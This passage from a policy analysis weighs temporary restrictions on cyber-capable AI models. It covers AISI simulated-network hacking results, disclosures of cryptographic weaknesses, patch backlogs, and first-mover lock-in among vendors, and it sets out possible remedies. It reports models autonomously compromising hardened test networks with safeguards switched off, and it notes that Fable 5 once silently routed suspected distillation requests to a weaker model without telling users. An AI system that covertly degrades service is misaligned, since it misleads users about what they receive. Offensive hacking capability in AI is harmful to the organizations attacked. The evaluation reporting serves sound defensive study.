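One candidate for C is the 168-day head start that Landolt and colleagues calculated for Mythos Preview. A more optimistic one is 77 days, which allows two weeks to write a patch and nine weeks to install it. A hospital with old software might need two years.

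| Time defenders need (C) | New generation every 147 days | New generation every 77 days | Random intervals averaging 147 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 77 days | 52% | 100% | 41% |
| 168 days | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 2 years | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The last column assumes that generations arrive at random, which gives the formula 1 − e^(−C/G). Some generations then arrive close together, so their restrictions overlap and leave longer gaps elsewhere. Random arrivals may be more realistic than a regular schedule because several companies release models independently.

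All three inputs are uncertain. The 168-day figure comes from a model of a single release, in which no newer AI model appears for 48 weeks. At the 2026 pace of releases, two more generations would arrive in that time. Landolt and colleagues leave repeated releases to future work.

The 77-day figure is based on the assumptions that defenders know about every flaw on the first day and that everybody installs the patches. The two-week figure is Anthropic's average for serious open-source flaws. The nine-week figure is the software industry's average repair time, which Landolt and colleagues took from the security company Edgescan.

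The 147 days are a single interval between two companies' announcements, and the result depends heavily on which models count as a generation. Anthropic also restricted Mythos 5, on June 9. If Mythos 5 counts as a generation, the interval splits into 63 and 84 days, and 77-day restrictions would cover 140 of the 147 days instead of about half. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about 77 days after it announced the limits on Astra. If new generations keep arriving at that pace, even the optimistic value of C leaves no gap between restrictions.

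OpenAI soon released Astra to the public and kept only its hacking ability restricted, so the restriction "in force" is also narrower than that phrase may suggest.

### From a weakly defended network to a hardened one

A new model should restart the clock only if it can do something dangerous that earlier models could not. The best public evidence comes from AISI's simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on "The Last Ones", a small and weakly defended network.

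The Last Ones attack takes 32 steps, and Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version completed it in six of ten attempts and also beat "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. The progress was not confined to one company, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

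AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The network simulates a company doing sensitive research, follows many recommended security practices and has no deliberately planted way in. The models started without a password and had to take control of the research systems. AISI published the results on December 1.

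| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Zero Energy was secure against GPT-5.6 Sol but insecure against the next generation, although nobody had weakened its defenses in between. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Only 54 days separated Sol's public launch from the announcement of the limits on Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, did faster and more cheaply what GPT-6 Astra could already do, and it is debatable whether that should count as a new window of attacker advantage.

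*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. AISI had disabled some Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September onward. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly, so they started with more access than AISI intended.

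In other respects, Zero Energy was probably harder to attack than many real companies because it had no careless employees or forgotten old servers. AISI also notes that a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

The absence of active defenders may matter most. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra's average success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its success at evading detection was 52%, compared with 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A company with a good team watching its network may therefore have lost much less security between July and September than a company without one, so a new model generation may restart the clock only for some defenders.

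### Attacks on encryption

A new model can also give attackers a temporary advantage in a different field. An unreleased Claude model found an attack on lattice cryptography, which Anthropic published on November 30. This kind of encryption relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and governments are adopting it because they expect quantum computers to break older methods.

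A panel of cryptographers assessed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack applies to structured lattices, which are built from components of size n. For a fixed number of components, a quantum computer would need roughly

n^(c · log n)

steps, where c is a constant. This grows much more slowly than an exponential function as n increases. But the current US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep n at 256 and get more security by adding components, so the improvement does not make them practical to break. The panel writes that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions, and that older attacks on them are cheaper.

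No offense window has opened here, because nobody can carry out the attack. The panel expects the attack to improve soon, though it is unclear whether improvements will threaten the standards. The panel recommends continuing the move to the new standards and building systems in which one encryption scheme can quickly replace another.

Another discovery looks more like the start of a period of attacker advantage. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that currently protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help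 people develop such attacks. The statement gives no date or milestone for lifting these limits.

Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If they need until the end of June, 207 days after the statement, C would exceed 147 days even for two rich companies that know exactly what the problem is. A hospital that has to wait for its suppliers will probably take much longer.

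For some secrets, the attacker's advantage can't end, because changing the encryption next year won't protect a message that someone recorded this year. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the National Security Agency warns adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages. The agency adds that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

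### Whether defenders speed up as well

Supporters of temporary limits can reply that each generation also helps defenders, so C should fall over time. There is good evidence that new models help defenders repair software. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched over a thousand in a month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

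But writing patches takes only two of the eleven weeks in C. If AI cut that time to zero, defenders would still need nine weeks to install the patches. Restrictions would then apply 43% of the time, instead of 52%, with a new generation every 147 days, and 82% of the time with one every 77 days. If patches still took two weeks to write but only two more to install, those shares would fall to 19% and 36%. Automatic updates would therefore reduce the time under restrictions far more than better patch-writing models would.

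The model by Landolt and colleagues gives the reply some further support. With one flaw, the median best head start fell from 25 weeks for OpenAI's o4-mini to 12 weeks for Mythos Preview. However, a shorter C doesn't help if G shrinks by the same proportion, and models also arrived faster. Seven months passed between o4-mini and the next model in their series, Claude Opus 4.5, but only about two between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

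Defenders may also be slower than attackers to use a new model. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This is plausible because an attacker whose AI agent crashes a server can try another target, whereas a hospital whose agent crashes one of its own servers may harm its patients.

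The alternative is to make G longer. Anthropic announced a six-week training delay in November. If every developer matched it once per generation, G would increase from 147 days to 189. Restrictions of 168 days would then apply 89% of the time, leaving three weeks of each generation unrestricted. If only Anthropic slowed down, its rivals' models would still restart the clock.

### Whether repairs last

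A patched flaw stays patched when a better model arrives, so defenders shouldn't have to start again with each generation. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each generation finds half of those that remain. If defenders fix everything it finds, 50 are left after the first generation, 25 after the second and about three after the fifth. Later generations create little work for defenders, so C falls. Like any argument from a finite stock of flaws, this assumes that developers don't add new ones too quickly.

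Defenders also have to finish one generation's repairs before the next generation adds more, and open-source maintainers are far from doing so. In the 164 days to November 2, they made 532 known patches to flaws reported by Anthropic, and 4,458 reported flaws still had no known patch. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost four years, or about nine model generations, even if Anthropic reported nothing else. The real backlog is smaller because some reports don't need a patch, but it would have to be about a ninth of that size for maintainers to clear it within one generation.

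Attacks in the autumn of 2026 give some support to the view that repairs last. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September. Attackers combined hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access. But the agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", so organizations that had already dealt with these weaknesses were presumably much safer.

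Those attackers were not known to be using anything as strong as Astra with its safeguards off. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models devised and tested their own ways of attacking well-protected services, something AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. Fixing known weaknesses keeps out attackers who rely on them, but it is less clear how long this will work against attackers who can do original research for a few hundred dollars.

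### Letting old capabilities go on schedule

Even if a new generation always arrives too soon, a limit on a particular capability can still expire. Under a rolling restriction, each capability becomes generally available after a set time, while newer ones stay restricted. A permanent restriction keeps a capability closed no matter how many generations have passed. If a rule freed each capability 180 days after its restriction began, the schedule for the two main cases of 2026 would be:

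| Capability | Restriction begins | Restriction ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking skills of Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | October 4, 2026 |
| Hacking skills of GPT-6 Astra | September 1, 2026 | February 28, 2027 |

The public would always be 180 days behind the approved users. If a new generation appeared every 147 days, the public would be one or two generations behind.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a schedule. In August, while Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the previous generation. In tests, it answered 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Loosening limits on older skills for approved users is a step toward a rolling restriction, but OpenAI did not loosen them for the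 public. Anthropic likewise adds new Mythos models to its vetted tiers without saying when the public will get access to the skills of the old ones.

A rolling restriction would be hard to implement with a filter. GPT-6.2 Astra can presumably do everything Mythos Preview could, and a request to exploit a flaw may look the same whether the task needs the older model's level of skill or the newer one's. The simplest solution is to offer Mythos Preview without its restrictions and keep the filters on newer models. The developer would then have to keep running a model it might prefer to retire, or publish its weights.

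The rule would also need to define when a clock starts. Otherwise a developer could relabel an old capability with each update and keep it restricted indefinitely. One option is to start a new clock only for a model that passes a fixed test that all earlier models failed. With Zero Energy as the test, GPT-6 Astra would start a new clock, but GPT-6.2 Astra would not. If a lower cost could cause serious harm by itself, the test could include a price limit, such as completing the attack for under $200. Someone would have to keep building harder tests, and Zero Energy took about as long to build as a model generation lasted.

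### When the newest capability is always closed

OODA Loop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* points out that other companies soon catch up with any particular capability. This doesn't settle the objection about power, because access to whatever capability is newest could still be restricted at all times.

How much a rolling restriction helps depends on what those excluded need. A small hospital mainly needs to be ahead of attackers. If most attackers are also half a year behind, the hospital can manage with older models and patches from better-equipped defenders. A security company competing against approved rivals needs the same tools they have, and it would be behind in every generation. A foreign government worried about espionage by a country whose agencies were on the approved list would have the same problem.

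Even if the delay stays constant, the difference in ability between restricted and available models can grow. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were only 54 days apart but performed very differently on Zero Energy. If progress speeds up, the same 180-day delay will leave excluded users further behind each year.

Supporters could fairly answer that access to the newest models is always restricted to some extent, because a developer has each model before anyone else, even when it releases the model to everybody as soon as testing ends. A rolling restriction lengthens that lead and shares it with approved users, some of whom may be the developer's competitors. It also gives defenders a lead over attackers, which protects them in the model by Landolt and colleagues.

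A rolling restriction therefore resolves the complaint that a few organizations will keep a capability from everyone else forever, but people can still object that the same companies and officials decide who gets each new model. Expiry dates can't fix that, because when the limit on one model ends, those companies and officials still choose who gets the next. Published admission criteria and a right of appeal would help more, because a small security company that met the criteria could then get the newest model on the same day as its largest rival.

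## Advantages that outlast a temporary limit

The sixth premise of the argument for temporary limits is that the advantages they create don't persist. Whether they do depends partly on who holds them. AI developers, security vendors that build products on a restricted model, and officials who decide on access all gain something from a limit, but rivals can take away a developer's advantage more easily than a vendor's or an official's. By the time a small security company gets the same model as its largest rival, for example, the rival may already have signed up the customers.

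### What economists have found about being first

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) used historical records of 36 product categories to study pioneers, the companies that enter a market first. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed, that pioneers' average market share was 10%, and that only 11% still led their market. In categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer led for a median of five years. Older studies had suggested that pioneers keep about 30% of the market, but Golder and Tellis objected that these studies left out pioneers that had gone out of business and let companies decide for themselves whether they had been first.

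*First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) concludes that first-mover advantages usually decay, and that rivals can easily overtake a pioneer when products improve fast. But it also cites evidence that a longer lead gives the pioneer a larger market share.

AI models lose their lead unusually fast. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. A leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks and falls by 96% in its first year, mostly because rivals release newer models. At that rate, it loses about 80% of its share in six months. A company that withholds a model from the public for half a year therefore gives up much of the time when the model would have sold best.

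However, the capability that a developer carries into its next models loses value more slowly, at roughly 40% to 50% a year. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models by editing one piece of text in their code, and Zhang and colleagues expect large enterprises to switch more slowly.

Once a restricted model becomes generally available, competing security vendors can build very similar products on it, so a latecomer may have nothing better to offer. In *Late Mover Advantage*, Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) found that innovative latecomers can outgrow a pioneer, but those that don't innovate win fewer repeat purchases.

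Generic drugs are a useful comparison because competing versions are nearly identical. *Pioneering advantage in generic drug competition* (Yu and Gupta, 2014) examined 49 drugs whose original makers lost patent exclusivity between 1992 and 2000. In the first three years, the earliest generic seller had substantially more market share and profit than the second and third. Yu and Gupta attribute this partly to pharmacies, which presumably have little reason to replace one copy with another. A hospital that already has a working security tool may also have little reason to switch.

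### How an early lead can last

Early users of a restricted model learn how to use it and build tools around it. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter, found that most groups of users gradually leave a model, but a few early groups stay. It attributes their loyalty to the model being the first that could do some task. Users who arrive once several models can do the task leave more readily. Mythos Preview may have gained such loyal users, since it could do security work that earlier models could not. A vendor's lead in know-how lasts only while rivals can't copy its methods and the methods still work with the next model. Anthropic announced in June that it was offering trusted security teams, on request, the tools it developed for Glasswing partners, which makes copying easier.

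Customers may also stay because switching is costly. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from an existing provider. Yet Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, and OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Companies mostly added suppliers instead of replacing them, so a market leader can lose its position even if few customers leave.

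Moving the data to another provider can be cheap. In an experiment with two providers, *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that the new provider charged 44% to 47% less to process a long conversation history than the old one would have charged to process it again from scratch. The old provider was far cheaper only while it still had the history stored. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that long-term memory and provider-specific tools are harder to move. For a hospital, retraining staff and checking that a new tool doesn't crash anything probably cost more than moving any of these.

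Companies that expect to lock customers in often compete hard for them beforehand, with low introductory prices. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Coordination and Lock-In*, argue that this early competition can adequately replace ordinary competition. A distribution limit weakens this early competition because excluded companies can't make a comparable offer while customers are choosing.

While access is restricted, the developer collects usage data and builds a reputation with security teams. Commey notes that controlled access protects these benefits whether or not it improves security. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, also lists customers' trust and private data among the things that protect established AI companies, but is unsure how long the data will help. Rivals may be able to reproduce much of the data's value through distillation, or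 training a model on another model's answers.

The Stimson Center recounts that Anthropic originally had Fable 5 pass suspected distillation requests to a weaker model without telling users, although it told them about switches made for other reasons. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologized and made these switches visible two days after the launch. Blocking distillation can keep dangerous skills from spreading, but it also protects the company from competitors, so it needs its own justification and end date, separate from those for the limits on hacking.

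Approved companies may gain a longer-lasting advantage by helping to write security standards. Anthropic says it wants to help the industry create standards for powerful cyber models. Madhavi Singh, in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'*, warns that practices the partners develop could become barriers for everyone else. If insurers began to require a scan by a Mythos-class model, companies without access would lose customers until the insurers changed their rules, even if the original limit had ended. A standard that required a result, such as fixing serious flaws within 30 days, would favor approved companies less than one that required a particular tool.

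The cost of getting approved can also keep small companies out. If vetting costs $200,000, a vendor with 1,000 customers pays $200 per customer, and one with 20 customers pays $10,000 per customer. The disadvantage should end when vetting is no longer required, but under a rolling restriction a newer model always requires it.

A rolling restriction could also renew the approved vendors' lead with each new model. Lieberman and Montgomery describe how Samsung stayed ahead through several generations of memory chips by reinvesting the high profits it made at the start of each generation, when it had little competition. Vendors that repeatedly got new models first could do the same, even if no single lead lasted long.

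No public figures seem to exist on how many contracts Glasswing partners won because of their early access, or on how much later models improved because of usage data from Mythos. The enterprise market share data ends in 2025, before Glasswing began. AI access limits could plausibly create lasting market lock-in, especially among vendors, but nobody has measured it.

### A six-month exclusive period

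Suppose 1,000 hospitals want a service that finds flaws in their software. Vendor A has access to a restricted model and vendor B doesn't. In six months, A signs 300 hospitals at $10,000 a month each. The developer then releases the model to everyone, and B launches an equally good service.

A hospital that changes vendors has to pay a one-time switching cost, S, to retrain staff and test the new tool. If it gains g dollars a month by changing and expects the gain to last H months, changing is worthwhile when

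g · H > S

| Situation after general release | g | H | Total gain | S | The hospital's best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B charges $1,000 a month less | $1,000 | 24 | $24,000 | $60,000 | Stay with A |
| B charges $1,000 less, and moving is easy | $1,000 | 24 | $24,000 | $10,000 | Move to B |
| B develops a much better service | $4,000 | 24 | $96,000 | $60,000 | Move to B |
| B's service is much better, but A will probably catch up in five months | $4,000 | 5 | $20,000 | $60,000 | Stay with A |

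The last row shows that fast progress doesn't always undo lock-in. If the best product changes every few months, no improvement lasts long enough to justify switching products.

In the first row, A keeps its 300 hospitals. If the two vendors split the other 700 evenly, A ends up with 650, or 65% of the market instead of the 50% it could expect without the limit. Suppose a fifth of all hospitals replace their main software each year, have to install a new security tool anyway, and split evenly between the vendors. The 15-point advantage A gained from the six-month limit then shrinks to 12 points after one year, 7.7 (about half) after three and 4.9 after five.

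If the limit lasted three months and A signed hospitals at the same rate, A would have 57.5% of the market, so its advantage would be half as large. B would also lose less if it could build its service on another developer's model before the limit ended. If customers could move easily, as in the second row, A would have to match B's price to keep them.

### Who got into Glasswing

Singh argues that Glasswing may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. The partners share information with one another, and companies outside the group get neither the model nor the shared practices. For example, she says Google could secure its browser before competitors could secure theirs. Mozilla's use of Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox weakens this example. Her argument is stronger for security vendors, because CrowdStrike was a partner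 and many smaller firms were not.

Singh also finds it unclear why Meta, Oracle and OpenAI were absent from the group. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, calls the group elite and limited but considers it a responsible and necessary response. OpenAI probably lost little by being left out, because it soon had a comparable model, but a small security vendor could not build its own.

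Foreign organizations had a similar problem. Just Security reported that most of the original partners were American and that European allies felt sidelined. It suggested that even companies in China and Russia might have to buy more from Glasswing partners to protect themselves. The Stimson Center expects dependence on American models to push some countries toward Chinese ones, which would weaken the American companies' advantage.

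Anthropic's June expansion added foreign partners, and the company said it intended to reach many more countries. But it emphasized attacks that could affect over 100 million people. An attack on a power company that serves a country of five million would affect far fewer, however much those customers depend on the company.

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford compliance contracts, while independent open-source maintainers have to deal with the flaws AI tools find. Ferreira (2026), in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, reports that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two people.

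Anthropic included nonprofit open-source security organizations in Glasswing from the start. According to Just Security, it committed $4 million in donations and $100 million in Mythos usage credits for the whole program. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others later joined Akrites, a Linux Foundation project to fix flaws in important open-source software, according to Akrites' announcement, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*.

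These are substantial replies, but most of the original funding was credit for using a model that finds more flaws, and maintainers were already asking for fewer reports. A maintainer who works alone in the evenings needs paid time or another programmer more than access to Mythos.

### Leverage, budgets and lobbying

Officials who control access to models gain leverage over the companies that make them. The Stimson Center raises the possibility that the June export controls served partly to discipline Anthropic, which had clashed with the government over military use of Claude. In March the Defense Department had labeled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to Just Security.

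Some evidence also supports the security explanation. Amazon had found a real way around Fable's safeguards, and officials sought limits on GPT-5.6 too, though they gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request. Both motives may have played a part, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell how much each one mattered.

Whatever its motive, the government kept some leverage by reserving the right to restore the controls. This leverage lasts as long as officials can plausibly block the next release, even after a limit on one model ends. But officials don't always get their way. Just Security reported in the spring that the administration was resisting Anthropic's plan to add 70 organizations to Glasswing, and in June Anthropic added about 150 after discussions with the government.

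Agencies can also come to depend on a limit for their staff and budgets, as the long history of nuclear secrecy suggests. The offices that review AI models are too new for us to know whether this will happen to them. An agency that also tests models for other reasons, or helps hospitals patch their software, has less to lose when a limit ends. The Stimson Center notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget for CISA, which helps defenders. If Congress expanded the offices that approve models and shrank CISA, more officials' jobs would depend on limits, and fewer officials would be working to make the limits unnecessary.

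Companies that benefit from a temporary privilege may lobby to keep it. In the United States, the first company to challenge a drug's patent with a generic version can get 180 days without competition from other generics, starting when it launches its product. According to a report by the FDA, the drug regulator, some patent settlements delay that launch. The first company then "parks" its exclusivity and keeps other generics off the market too.

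Generic drug makers can earn six months of exclusivity for challenging patents. When Congress considered a bill to change this system, their trade group, the Association for Accessible Medicines, defended it in *The First (Price) Cut Is the Steepest*, arguing that patients would otherwise wait years longer for the first generic. The group may be right, because the exclusivity is meant to reward those challenges. A limit on access to AI models isn't meant to reward anyone, but the case shows that beneficiaries can organize to defend a six-month privilege, and that such a period should start on a date they can't postpone.

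No Glasswing partner is publicly known to have lobbied to keep others out. The lobbying that Axios reported came from organizations seeking access. Partners could begin lobbying against wider access once they have built profitable products on restricted models.

### Remedies and their security costs

| Remedy | What it would mainly reduce | Cost to the defenders' head start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad eligibility for defenders | Exclusion of small organizations and countries | Possibly large, because more users means more leaks |
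| No commercial use of restricted models | Vendors' early contracts | Large if it applies to security vendors |
| Equal pricing | Large customers' cost advantage | Almost none |
| Published access decisions | Favoritism | Small if names stay private at first |
| Outside appeal | Favoritism and officials' leverage | Small if access waits for the decision |
| Access for all competing vendors on one date | One vendor's lead over another | A delay until enough vendors pass vetting |

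Broad eligibility helps the most defenders, but each approved organization gives attackers another possible way in. The true rate of leaks is unknown, but if each organization had a 0.1% chance a month of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak in six months would be about 26% with 50 organizations and 70% with 200. Such a leak does much less harm than stolen weights because the developer can shut off a stolen account. The developer could also give newer or smaller applicants a version that finds flaws but refuses to write exploits.

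Singh suggests that regulators check whether partners use the model only to make their systems more secure, not to improve their products. This test is hard to apply to a browser maker, since a safer browser is a better product. A complete ban on commercial use would be harmful if applied to security vendors, because many hospitals can only get the model's protection by buying it from a vendor. A narrower rule could let vendors sell protection during the limit but forbid exclusive deals.

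Equal pricing would stop a developer from favoring its largest customers, but it shouldn't prevent discounts for maintainers and public hospitals. A published discount for everyone in those groups would be fair enough. But a low price doesn't help an organization that has nobody to use the model.

If a developer immediately published every recipient's name, attackers could learn whose accounts to steal. The developer could instead publish its criteria, the number of applications and the reasons for refusals, and release the names when the limit ends. Appeals would have to be fast, since a three-month appeal would use up half of a six-month head start. The people hearing appeals would need access to confidential security information and would have to be independent of both the developer and the officials who had objected.

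Giving competing vendors access on the same day would have kept A from signing 300 hospitals before B could start. But if the developer had waited a month for B to pass vetting, A's customers would have lost a month of protection. Setting a fixed start date for all vendors qualified by then would limit the delay, but a vendor that failed vetting or applied late would still fall behind.

Singh also recommends that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of a planned collaboration under antitrust law but doesn't rule out later enforcement. The letter could cover how long the exclusive period lasts and what information partners may share. The department issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

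Another remedy would lower the switching cost itself. A rule could require vendors with early access to let customers leave without a penalty after general release, and to hand over those customers' scan results and settings in a format that competitors can use. If this cut the switching cost from $60,000 to $10,000, a hospital in the example would leave A for a rival that charged $1,000 a month less. The rule would not help attackers, and defenders could keep their whole head start.
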